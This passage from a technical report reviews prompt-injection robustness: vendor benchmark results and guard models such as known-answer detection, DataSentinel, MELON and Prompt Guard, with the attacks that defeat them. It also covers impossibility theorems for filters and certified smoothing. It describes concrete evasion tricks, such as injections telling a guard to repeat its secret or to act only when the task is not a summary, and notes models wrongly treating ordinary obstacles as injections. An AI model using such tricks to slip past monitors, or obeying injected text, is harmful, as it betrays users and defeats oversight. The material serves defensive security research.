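| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | People in public contests, whose attacks Gray Swan reused | 1, 10 and 15 | 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% | Not reported |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, same 40 scenarios | A stronger version of Shade | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
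| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Shade | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
| Browser, 110 scenarios | Professional red-teamers | 10 per scenario | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | None |

In the coding and computer-use tests, the safeguards are the probes that Anthropic runs on tool outputs. In the browser test, they also include a classifier that can block the agent's tool calls.

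The first row comes from a series of public competitions described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), whose team includes staff from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the British and American government institutes for AI security. Gray Swan kept 1,804 attacks that had worked across several models and ran them on newer ones. Among models from companies other than Anthropic, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic reports results only for models that contestants had not attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model would make it look worse than its rivals.

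Fable 5.1's 0.7% at ten attempts is probably a large improvement on Opus 4.5's 33.6%, but the benchmark has changed. TechFeed reports that Gray Swan's current benchmark replaced an older one because Claude models had nearly saturated it.

Even results from different versions of the same benchmark can't be compared directly. In the summer version, which had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 was 2.0% after 15 attempts. In September, with nine more scenarios and several hundred more attacks, the rate was 4.8%. The September test also included a fallback that hands some requests to an older model, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

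That fallback distorts the coding results much more. When a separate classifier suspects a cybersecurity risk, Anthropic's system passes the request from Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 4.8. In the first Shade test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests, so the 9.26% mainly measures the older model. VentureBeat had earlier reported a similar 7.03% for Opus 4.8 in its own coding test.

In the stronger Shade test, every successful attack went through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. But the classifier determined which requests Fable 5.1 answered and may have sent the more dangerous ones to Opus 4.8, so this result doesn't show that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest. For a user, the agent is only as robust as whichever model answers. Anthropic says it is working on how these classifiers interact.

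The two Shade tests also show that a safeguard may help little against an attacker who keeps trying. In the stronger test, the probes cut the success rate per attempt by more than three quarters, but the number of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded fell only from 38 to 36.

Anthropic considers this test highly permissive towards the attacker. Gray Swan optimised the attacker on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with each failed attempt. This objection is fair for a company's internal coding agent but weaker for a widely sold mail assistant, because an attacker can subscribe to the same product and practise on their own inbox first.

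Shade wasn't fully adaptive either. Gray Swan trained the first version against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on Fable 5.1. The browser attacks came from tests on Opus 4.7. Attacks developed directly against Fable 5.1 might succeed more often, particularly in the browser test, where the full safeguards stopped every attack. If the 110 browser scenarios are treated as independent, zero successes is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.7% of scenarios. That estimate applies only to attacks like those in the test.

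A more capable model isn't necessarily more robust. Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, had the lowest attack success rate per attempt without safeguards in both coding tests and in the browser test. With thinking on, the stronger Shade succeeded in 19.47% of attempts against Sonnet 5, compared with 90.93% against Opus 5. With the probes running, the rates were 15.76% for Sonnet 5 and 18.21% for Opus 5. The probes seem to catch most of the attacks that fool Opus 5 but few of those that fool Sonnet 5.

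OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. 鲍, in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, gives scores from the October system card for two GPT-6 models. GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% on tests of the instruction hierarchy and 97.13% on indirect prompt injection. GPT-6 Luna scored 99.79% and 95.80%. If these are shares of attacks resisted, about one in 35 indirect injections succeeded against Sol, the better model.

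OpenAI's automated method, GPT-Red, generated the attacks, but the article gives neither the number of attempts nor the safeguards in use, so these scores cannot be fairly ranked against Anthropic's. The article also reports that, as a side effect, the models sometimes mistook an ordinary obstacle for a prompt injection attack in other safety tests.

Both companies have since released newer models, described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), both from November.

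### What the developers conclude

In July, Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and found this more exciting than its other scores. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* made a stronger claim, because no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. In the September card, which used a new set of 110 scenarios, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in seven scenarios with the safeguards off and in none with them on. The safeguards may therefore be responsible for much of the zero success rate in both tests.

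Anthropic doesn't claim the problem is solved. It warns in the September card that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and it now uses the stronger Shade attacker as its main coding test, even though the results look much worse.

OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's March 2026 guidance, OpenAI observed that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. It advised developers to design systems that limit the damage when manipulation succeeds, rather than rely on recognising every hostile input.

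OpenAI reported in *GPT-Red* (July 2026) that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests. It had therefore used self-play to train an automated attacker that could find weaknesses to fix before release. Training against such an attacker should make models harder to fool, but it can only correct the failures that the attacker finds.

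## Guard models that are open to the same attack

A developer who doesn't trust the agent's model to resist every injection can add a guard model that reads each email first. But the guard would base its decision on text that the attacker wrote.

### The recursion argument

Willison (2022) raised this objection in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, five days after he named prompt injection. Developers had proposed classifying text before the model reads it, or checking the output before the user receives it. Willison's favourite counter-attack, by Marco Bueno, was a single text containing an instruction for the application to drop its task and another for the injection detector to report that nothing was wrong.

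Let *x* be the attacker's text. Let *A*(*x*) = 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's goal after reading *x*, and let *G*(*x*) = 1 if the guard flags *x*. Without a guard, the attacker needs a text with *A*(*x*) = 1, and adding a guard adds the condition *G*(*x*) = 0. A second guard *H* that checks the first must read either *x* or something the first guard wrote about *x*, so its output also depends on *x*. The attacker then also needs *H*(*x*) = 0. However many guards the developer adds, the system is still a learned function of *x*, and nobody knows how to prove that no text gets through.

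Such a text may not exist, since each guard rules out some attacks, and any that remain may be rare and hard to find. It follows only that adding learned guards can't prove that no attack will succeed, even if the success rate is low. Willison went further, saying that a defence that works 99% of the time is no good because attackers will find the other 1%. Whether they will depends on how hard those attacks are to find, which researchers have to measure.

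### Obeying the attacker and misjudging the text

A guard model that is given its task in a prompt can fail by following instructions in the email it is checking, as in Bueno's attack. A plain classifier such as Prompt Guard 2 has no prompt to override, so if an email contained an instruction to return a low score, the classifier would score that instruction like the rest of the text.

An attacker can still look for wording that the classifier scores as harmless but the agent obeys. Nasr and colleagues found many such texts. One that got past Protect AI's classifier presented deleting a file as a company's normal procedure after rescheduling a meeting. A stricter threshold might catch it, but would also flag more ordinary office mail. A prompted guard can also mistake an attack for harmless text, and it is itself open to prompt injection.

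Using several models in a debate doesn't remove either weakness. In *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025), one model generates arguments that a text is an injection, another generates arguments that it is harmless, and a judge model decides. All three work from the attacker's text or from arguments about it.

Wu and Maslowski compared the court with a single judge on 5,000 attacks from a public contest. With Google's Gemma-3-12B, the detection rate fell from 95.7% for the single judge to 73.8% for the court. With Llama-3.3-8B, it fell from 59.8% to 14.9%. Only the small model Phi-4-mini improved, from 17.4% to 25.6%. The court also raised fewer false alarms. On harmless prompts full of suspicious words, Gemma's accuracy rose from 58.5% to 73.6%. Raising a single detector's threshold would have roughly the same effect, since it would catch fewer attacks and raise fewer false alarms. None of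 the attacks were adapted to the court.

### A guard that has to repeat a secret

Known-answer detection, which Yohei Nakajima proposed in 2022, tries to make use of a guard's tendency to obey:

1. The program generates a random secret, such as a string of seven letters.
2. It tells the guard to repeat the secret once and ignore the text that follows, and then adds the email.
3. If the guard's output contains the secret, the program passes the email to the agent. If the secret is missing, the program assumes that the guard followed an instruction in the email, and flags it.

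*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) found this detector the most effective of those it compared. The detector missed attacks that were too weak to override the instruction to repeat the secret, though some of them could still hijack the application.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, tried to fix this by making the guard easier to hijack. They trained it as a game between an attacker and a detector. Let *k* be the secret, *x* a text containing an injection and *x*₀ a clean one. *L*(*k*|*x*) is a loss that is small when the guard is likely to output the secret after reading *x*. *M*(*y*|*x*) is a similar loss that is small when the application's own model is likely to produce *y*, the output the attacker wants. The training alternates between two steps:

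- **Attacker's step:** change *x* to reduce *L*(*k*|*x*) + α*M*(*y*|*x*), so that the guard repeats the secret and the application does what the attacker wants.
- **Guard's step:** change the guard's weights to reduce −*L*(*k*|*x*) + β*L*(*k*|*x*₀), so that the guard loses the secret when there is an injection and repeats it when there is none.

The constants α and β set the balance within each step. To save computation, the attacker's step optimises only a short string that joins the clean text to the injection, and uses the same string for every pair of tasks.

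The trained guard raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of the existing attacks. It also did well against the adaptive attacks that its developers tried when the injected task differed from the user's, but it did worse when the two tasks were the same. An example is a spam message written to make a spam filter label it legitimate.

### Why the secret doesn't stay secret

The attacker can't guess the secret, but it is in the same prompt as the attacker's text. Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, exploited this by injecting an instruction to repeat the secret if the model has just been asked to, and otherwise to carry out the attacker's task. The guard has been asked, so it repeats the secret, while the application carries out the attacker's task.

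In this design, an attack passes the check if the guard repeats the secret, either because it follows the original instruction (with probability ε₁) or because it follows the attacker's instruction to do the same (with probability ε₂). The total chance of a miss is therefore ε₁ + ε₂. DataSentinel's training reduces ε₁ by making the guard more likely to obey the injected text, but this increases ε₂. The guard catches an attack of this kind only when it follows neither instruction, so a guard that always followed one of them would miss every such attack.

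Choudhary and colleagues tested the trained guard on seven text-processing tasks. It caught between 1% and 13% of the attacks for six of the injected tasks, and 53.5% for the seventh, summarisation, which had been used in its training. In the worst case, with sentiment analysis as the injected task and Claude 4 Sonnet as the application's model, the attack both passed the guard and made the model give the attacker's answer 88.8% of the time.

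They also report that the training made the guard much worse than the original model at catching these attacks, but this comparison is misleading. The original model caught most attacks because it flagged nearly everything, including between 79% and 100% of clean texts. The training produced a usable detector, but a simple attack can defeat it.

Hiding the wording of the check wouldn't help much, because an attacker can also write an injection that behaves differently depending on the application's task. A similar trick works against MELON, which runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one for a summary. If the same tool call appears in both runs, MELON flags it as coming from the outside text. Nasr and colleagues got past MELON in 76% of cases on Llama-3.3-70B without knowledge of the defence. With full knowledge, their search found injections with instructions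 to take the harmful action only if the task was not a summary, and the rate rose to 95%.

They also defeated DataSentinel with a different attack, which redefined the user's task instead of openly replacing it. A request to judge the sentiment of a text became a request to detect spam.

### Twelve defences against a determined attacker

These were two of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, some designed to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks. The reported attack success rates had been near zero for most of the twelve, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

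Every attack used the same loop of proposing a text, scoring the result, and using the promising attempts to write better ones. For the agent defences, one language model wrote new versions of the text and another scored their progress from 1 to 10. When there was a detector, the attacker also received the detector's score. The search could make up to 800 attempts on each of 80 combinations of user task and injection task from AgentDojo.

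The table gives the share of combinations in which at least one attempt succeeded, so the figures aren't success rates per attempt. The last column gives the share of AgentDojo's user tasks that the agent completed.

| Guard | Gemini 2.5 Pro: stock attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | Meta SecAlign: stock attack | Meta SecAlign: search | GPT-5 Mini: search | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
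| None | 30% | 100% | 5% | 96% | 75% | 74.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 4% | 95% | 75% | 72.2% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 6% | 94% | 81% | 39.2% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 4% | 82% | 56% | 58.8% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 84% | 71% | 57.7% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 64% | 49% | 39.2% |

The Protect AI row leaves out some injection tasks that the guard's false alarms made impossible. This may explain why GPT-5 Mini looks worse with that guard than without one. Model Armor is a commercial filter from Google.

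The stock attack never succeeded against the combination of two learned defences, Meta SecAlign and MELON, but the search succeeded in 84% of cases. PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but with it in place Gemini completed only about half as many user tasks. PIGuard's high false-positive rate on ordinary tool outputs probably explains much of both results, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would remain resistant at a threshold developers could use in practice.

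They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the automated search both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. The guards did make some attacks harder. In one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of submissions that worked fell from 11.1% without MELON to 0.4% with it.

These conditions favour the attacker. A stranger emailing someone else's assistant doesn't usually see a detector's score or get 800 tries, unless they practise on their own account first. The models are also from 2025, though newer ones still seem to be vulnerable. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that human attackers may be running out of successful attacks on Google's Gemini models. The paper's more capable automated attacker still reliably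 got models to follow instructions in tool outputs, including models that had seemed robust on public benchmarks. The attacker's goals were random harmless actions, so the test measures whether models follow instructions from the wrong source, and a model that fails it might still refuse to send an account number to a stranger.

*AutoPI* (2026) points out that even a strong adaptive test can overstate a defence's robustness if it leaves out a whole way of constructing injections. Its method therefore searches for attacks that differ substantially from one another.

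### Attacks through the weights

Nasr and colleagues attacked the agent defences without access to the models' weights. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) used the weights to attack StruQ, SecAlign and a detector called Attention Tracker. Their main attack, GCG, uses gradients to choose token replacements that make the model more likely to give the attacker's answer.

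StruQ and SecAlign use reserved tokens as boundaries. The adaptive attack instead used ordinary tokens whose internal vectors are close to those of the reserved tokens. The filter let them through because it checked only for exact copies.

The scores below measure how well the model performed the attacker's task, on a scale from 0 to 1. They come from 50 cases in OpenPromptInjection, a collection of language tasks, and 25 in MMLU-PI, a set of multiple-choice questions with injections.

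| Model | OpenPromptInjection: ordinary GCG | OpenPromptInjection: adaptive GCG | MMLU-PI: ordinary GCG | MMLU-PI: adaptive GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, undefended | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With StruQ | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| With SecAlign | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

SecAlign had reported a score of 0 against GCG, and StruQ had reported 0.04, but mostly in tests with a single injected instruction to print a fixed phrase. Much of the apparent protection disappeared when a wider range of tasks was injected, even before the attack was adapted. GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained on the instruction hierarchy, did poorly against a handwritten attack that needed no access to its weights, with scores of 0.68 and 0.75.

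Attention Tracker flags a text when the model's attention shifts away from the user's instruction. It had an AUC of 1.00 on both benchmarks, but at its default threshold it missed 69% of the attacks on MMLU-PI. Jia and colleagues then searched for text that would evade the detector and still produce the attacker's answer. By changing both the injected instruction and the string before it, they evaded detection in 96% of cases on one benchmark and all cases on the other. This casts doubt on Choudhary and colleagues' suggestion that better detectors could use attention to trace how a model reached its output.

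### How much a second layer adds

Suppose that an agent obeys 10% of attacks and a guard misses 10%. An attack succeeds only if both fail on the same text. If the failures are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attacks succeed. If the guard misses exactly the attacks that the agent obeys, 10% succeed, the same as without a guard. If the two never fail on the same text, no attacks succeed.

Between these cases, the joint failure rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two failures. At a correlation of 0.5, the rate is 5.5%, so a thousand hostile emails would produce 55 successful attacks instead of the 10 expected if the failures were independent. A developer needs to measure how often the guard misses attacks that fool the agent, which could be very different from its overall miss rate.

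The closest direct evidence comes from Jia and colleagues, who found that every text that evaded Attention Tracker also made the model give the attacker's answer. But they searched for texts that did both, and the detector used the same small model as the application. The result shows that an attacker can make the detector and the application fail together, but not how often they would fail together otherwise.

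In Anthropic's coding tests, the probes helped Claude Opus 5 far more than Claude Sonnet 5, which suggests that the overlap can vary considerably between models. If the probes' misses were independent of the agent's failures, we'd expect the probes to cut both models' attack success rates by about the same fraction. Perhaps Sonnet 5 already resists the attacks that are easiest to detect, so most of the remaining ones are hard for the probes to detect too. The comparison is rough, because the attacker may have tried different texts when the probes were on.

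Some evidence also suggests that layering defences can help a great deal. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) let an adaptive attacker try to extract three secrets from a chatbot's prompt. The attacks came directly through the user's input, so they don't closely match hostile email. Each defence that relied on a prompt or on screening the input suffered a near-total leak within 277 rounds of ten attacks. When the researchers combined these defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst leak scored too low to have contained any of the secrets. They ran this combination only once, and the attacker had no inside knowledge of it.

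An attacker who gets feedback can reduce the value of independent layers. With two layers that each stop 90% of attacks, blind guessing would take 100 attempts on average. An attacker who can see which layer stopped each attempt might need ten attempts to find a text that works on the agent and ten rewordings to get it past the guard, or about 20 in total, provided that the rewordings still work on the agent. In the AgentDojo tests, the median number of attempts before a first success against Gemini 2.5 Pro was 13 without a guard, and between 20 and 46 with one of the guards in the table. These medians exclude failed searches, but they suggest that the guards often multiplied the number of attempts needed by two or three rather than ten.

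### Keeping the attacker's text away from the check

One way to avoid the recursion is to show the guard only the user's request and the agent's proposed action, so that the attacker can no longer address the guard directly. If the user asks for a summary of the day's mail and the agent tries to look up the account number, the guard can flag the lookup without reading any email.

The action can still carry the attacker's words. A hijacked assistant might write an outgoing email whose body contains a message for the guard. The program could hide the body and show only the tool and the recipient, but then the guard couldn't see that the body contained the account number. Answering the accountant is an even harder task to guard, because the request and the action don't reveal whether the address belongs to her. If the guard opens her email to find out, it is reading untrusted text again.

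Two kinds of guard, such as a text classifier and a probe on the model's activations, may fail on different attacks. Fewer attacks would then get past both, but the attacker could still search for a text that does.

A check written in ordinary code has no instructions for an attacker to override. In the experiment by Deep and colleagues, a filter that blocked any response containing parts of the secret prompt was the only single defence with no recorded leaks. But the test also counted leaks by looking for exact matches, so the result shows only that the filter blocked exact copies. As the researchers acknowledge, a response that encoded a secret or spelled it out letter by letter would have passed the filter and gone uncounted.

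A filter that searches the mail assistant's outgoing mail for the account number would have the same gap. A rule that allows mail only to addresses the user has approved would avoid this gap, because rewriting the number doesn't change the recipient.

There is little adaptive testing of such checks. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks tool calls against fixed rules, with the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over three runs, the defence cut the success rate of AgentDojo's stock attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to get around the defence did no better, at 2.6%. This was a much weaker test than the twelve learned defences faced, because it used one handwritten template and no automated search. Rule-based checks can also be open to prompt injection if a model writes or updates the rules after reading untrusted text, because the attacker can then try to influence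 the rules.

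## What can be proved about filters

Nasr and colleagues broke most of the twelve defences they attacked, but a better filter might still work. A proof could show that every filter of a certain kind must fail, or that a particular filter works on a whole class of texts. Researchers have proved some results of both kinds, and these depend heavily on what counts as a filter and which texts the proof covers.

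### A theorem about filters that rewrite prompts

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a filter that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. Let *X* be the space of possible prompts. A continuous risk score *f* gives each prompt a number, and a threshold τ separates safe prompts, with *f*(*x*) < τ, from unsafe ones, with *f*(*x*) > τ. The filter *D* turns a prompt *x* into another prompt *D*(*x*). A developer might want it to have three properties:

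- *D* is continuous, so that similar prompts have similar rewrites.
- *D* leaves safe prompts alone: *D*(*x*) = *x* whenever *f*(*x*) < τ.
- *D* makes everything safe: *f*(*D*(*x*)) < τ for every *x*.

No filter can have all three if *X* is connected, meaning that it is in one piece, and contains both safe and unsafe prompts.

The simplest case is the interval from 0 to 1, with *f*(*x*) = *x* and τ = 0.5. The filter has to leave 0.4, 0.49, 0.499 and so on unchanged. These numbers approach 0.5, so continuity forces *D*(0.5) = 0.5. But 0.5 is not below the threshold, so the filter has let through a prompt that doesn't count as safe.

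The general proof uses the same argument. Let *S* be the set of safe prompts and *F* the set of prompts that *D* leaves unchanged.

1. Because *D* is continuous, *F* is closed, which means that it contains all its limit points. (This step also needs a mild technical condition on *X*, that any two prompts have separate neighbourhoods.)
2. *F* contains *S*, so it also contains every limit point of *S*.
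3. Because *f* is continuous, *S* is open. In a connected space, only the empty set and the whole space are both open and closed. *S* is neither of these, so it isn't closed, and it has a limit point *z* outside itself.
4. As a limit of safe prompts, *z* can't score above τ, and as a prompt outside *S* it can't score below τ. So *f*(*z*) = τ. Since *D* leaves *z* unchanged, *f*(*D*(*z*)) = τ, and the output isn't safe.

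Bhatt and colleagues checked this proof and some 360 related theorems in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. The check shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that real prompts and filters satisfy them.

A filter can also fail at just one prompt. On the interval, a filter that leaves safe prompts alone and sends every other *x* to 1 − *x* is continuous and fails only at 0.5. It turns 0.7 into 0.3, which is comfortably safe, and 0.51 into 0.49, which is barely safe. A further theorem limits how safe a filter can make prompts near *z*. If *f* changes at most *L* times as fast as the prompt, and *D* at most *K* times as fast, then a prompt at distance δ from *z* still scores at least τ − *LK*δ after filtering.

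Some prompts stay strictly above the threshold only if the risk rises more steeply near *z* than the filter can compensate for, which never happens in the interval example. Bhatt and colleagues also acknowledge that the theorem poses no practical problem if prompts at the threshold do no damage. If real harm starts at 0.5, a developer could set τ to 0.3, but the filter would then rewrite some harmless prompts.

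### Detectors, and text that comes in whole tokens

Without the continuity requirement, a filter can have both of the other properties. For example, it can leave everything below 0.5 unchanged and send everything else to 0. A program that drops emails flagged by a detector does roughly this. Two nearly identical emails can score 0.49 and 0.51, in which case the agent reads the first in full and never sees the second.

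So the theorem doesn't apply to Prompt Guard 2 or to any other detector that blocks text that scores above a threshold. The paper's introduction lists classifiers that flag suspicious prompts among the defences it addresses, but the paper later excludes discrete classifiers and systems that can reject input, along with output filters, combinations of defences, human review, safety training and changes to the model's architecture. That leaves filters that smoothly rewrite text, which are a small part of the defences in use.

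An experiment in the paper supports the same point, perhaps unintentionally. Bhatt and colleagues scored prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid by how indirect each request was and how much it invoked authority. Of 82 filled cells, 66 were unsafe. A simulated filter that could jump up to eight grid steps left none of them unsafe. A smooth filter left 68 cells unsafe, but the researchers had designed it to move prompts in directions that hardly reduced risk. The result confirms the theorem's prediction for three particular cells but is little evidence about smooth filters built to help. Both filters moved points on a grid without rewriting any text.

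More basically, the theorem doesn't apply directly to text. Prompts are strings of whole tokens with nothing in between, so the space of prompts isn't connected and every function on it is continuous. Bhatt and colleagues respond that risk scores measured on finitely many prompts can always be extended to a continuous function on a connected space, where the theorem holds. This is true, but the troublesome prompt *z* may then lie between two real prompts, so nobody could write it.

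They also prove a result for finite sets, which does apply to text of limited length. If a filter leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe one safe, it must give the same output for at least two different inputs. Suppose it turns a hostile email *u* into a safe email *D*(*u*). Since it leaves safe emails unchanged, it also outputs *D*(*u*) when the input is *D*(*u*) itself. So a filter that leaves safe prompts unchanged and never gives two inputs the same output can't make any unsafe prompt safe.

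This is hardly a drawback for a mail assistant. A filter that replaced every hostile email with the same harmless notice would satisfy the theorem and protect the user completely. A developer who wants a record of attacks has to log the emails before filtering them. The main obstacle is deciding which emails are hostile, and both theorems assume that the risk score is already available.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

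*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter much weaker than its model can be unable to make this decision. In the paper's setting, some prompts make an untrusted model produce harmful output. People training the filter may query the model and see its answers, but the filter does not have full access to the model's weights or architecture. The filter must run much faster than the model and let through nearly all innocent prompts, which are drawn from a highly varied source.

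They prove that for any such source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts that is computationally indistinguishable from the innocent one. Any filter within the time limit therefore does barely better than guessing at telling the two apart. Producing the harmful prompts takes about as much computation as producing the innocent ones. On nearly all innocent prompts the model behaves exactly like an ordinary one, so tests on normal traffic would reveal almost nothing.

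The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to make but take a long time to solve, even with many processors. The formal version relies on a puzzle from 1996 that is widely believed to be secure against ordinary computers, though a quantum computer could break it.

Here "much faster" means that if the model needs time *t* per token, the filter's running time grows more slowly than *t*^ε, for some constant ε between 0 and 1. If ε were ½ and the model took a trillion steps, the filter would have fewer than about a million. The theorem doesn't cover a guard model with a tenth of the agent's computing power, because the two differ only by a constant factor. It also doesn't cover probes on the agent's own activations, because these use all the computation the agent has done.

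Ball and colleagues also prove versions of the result in which no polynomial-time filter works, even one more powerful than the model. These versions assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, for example through a shared secret key. They call such cooperation uncommon today, but it resembles the behaviour of a model that someone has deliberately tampered with.

A separate theorem covers filters on the model's output. It too holds for filters stronger than the model, but only where harm is hard to judge, as with a business plan whose consequences are difficult to foresee. According to the paper, output filters are trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise.

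"On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment" concludes that a system's judgement can't be separated from its intelligence. A weak filter may miss harmful prompts that a strong model understands. A filter as capable as the model might catch them, but then someone has to make sure the filter is trustworthy, and if it is, it is unclear why anyone would still need the untrusted model.

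This conclusion is broader than the theorem. The proof shows that some models can't be protected in this way, so no general method can produce a reliable, low-compute filter for every model without looking inside it. It doesn't show that any model now on sale has this weakness, and Ball and colleagues concede that the one they construct may be contrived. They reply that vulnerabilities in cryptography have often looked contrived until someone exploited them, and cite the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. That is a good reason not to treat a low-compute filter as a guarantee, but it doesn't indicate how often such a filter will fail.

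### From harmful requests to injected instructions

Ball and colleagues mainly consider users who ask a model for something harmful, such as instructions for making a bomb. Their argument should also apply to indirect injection, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the prompt. Ordinary email can serve as the innocent source, and an injected instruction can replace the harmful request. The gap in computing power is also realistic for agents, because a small detector makes one quick pass over 512 tokens, while the agent may reason about the same email for minutes.

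However, whether an injection is harmful depends less on its text than on who sent it and what the user asked for. If the user has told the assistant to do what the accountant asks, her request for the account number is legitimate, but the same request from an impostor is an attack. A filter that reads only the email lacks the information it needs to tell them apart, and if the two emails are identical, no amount of computing power will help. Bhatt and colleagues' risk score has the same problem. To describe injections, it would have to depend on the user's request and the sender as well as the words.

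Harmful outputs are often easier to filter in agents than in chatbots. A chatbot's harmful answer may be hard to recognise, but a few lines of code can check for an email to an unapproved address. Many tool calls therefore fall in the category where Ball and colleagues consider output filtering trivial. Such checks don't detect a misleading summary, because it contains no forbidden action.

### Certificates for small edits

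Researchers can prove positive results about particular classifiers if they limit the changes an attacker may make. The usual method, randomised smoothing, would work like this for a classifier that screens email:

1. The program makes thousands of copies of the email and deletes each token in each copy with some fixed probability, say 90%.
2. The classifier labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the verdict.
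3. Suppose an attacker replaces *r* tokens in the original. A copy that has lost all *r* of them is the same as before. This happens with probability 0.9^*r*, so the change can affect at most a share 1 − 0.9^*r* of the copies.

If the classifier labels 95% of the copies hostile and the attacker replaces five tokens, at least 0.95 − (1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 54% of the new copies will still be labelled hostile. That is a majority, so the verdict does not change. With six replacements the guaranteed share falls to 48%, so the certificate covers at most five. In practice the program estimates the shares from a sample of copies, so the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence.

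Earlier versions of this method already covered insertions, deletions and replacements, but they used the same deletion rate for every text. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the rate with the length of the text, because long texts remain recognisable after losing more of their tokens. On four tasks, including spam detection, its certificate covered over 50% more edits on average than those of earlier methods, and accuracy fell by at most two percentage points.

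They also report that the number of texts covered by a typical certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a text of a few hundred tokens and a vocabulary of about 50,000, this amounts to only about five more permitted edits, because each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by roughly a million.

An attacker can easily make more changes than that by rewording the whole email. Huang and colleagues call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. Edit distance can also be small when the meaning changes, because deleting the word "not" is a single edit. *CluCERT* (2025) also certifies classifiers against a defined set of edits, in this case the replacement of a few words.

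The certificate also covers only the neighbours of one given text. This is well suited to image recognition, where an attacker may have to start from an existing photograph. But someone writing a hostile email can start from scratch, and if the classifier wrongly passes that email, the certificate guarantees only that the classifier will pass similar emails too. Smoothing might still be useful against copied attacks, which made up most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed on the web, but it is slow. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 samples for each prediction and 4,000 for each certificate. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 needs 19 milliseconds for 512 tokens, so 5,000 passes one after another would take about a minute and a half.

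### A certificate on the classifier's internal representation

Certifying that a classifier flags every text with a certain meaning would be more useful. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, point out that nobody has found a workable way to define such a set of texts in terms of tokens. They defined it in terms of the classifier's internal activations instead. A typical classifier turns a text into a vector *h* of these activations and flags the text if σ(*w*·*h* + *b*) exceeds a threshold, where *w* and *b* are learned and σ is an increasing function with values between 0 and 1.

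A box was drawn around the vectors of 10,000 toxic texts. Because σ is increasing, the lowest score in the box is at one corner, and a single calculation finds it. If the classifier flags that corner, it flags every point in the box.

All three classifiers they trained failed with both one large box and several small ones. The best, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had an AUC of 0.994 in ordinary testing. The lowest corner need not match any real text, so a failure could be an artefact of the box. But each classifier also gave some of the 10,000 toxic texts scores of 0.07 or less, far below its threshold, and ordinary testing would have found those misses too.

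A more forgiving method fits bell-shaped distributions to the toxic vectors and calculates what share the classifier would flag. That share was 90% for the classifier based on GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its share to 100%, but it then also flagged 59 of 100 harmless test texts.

These certificates concern toxicity, not injections, and they cover only the last step of the classifier. An attacker's new wording could produce a vector outside the certified region, where there is no guarantee.

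### What zero successes can show

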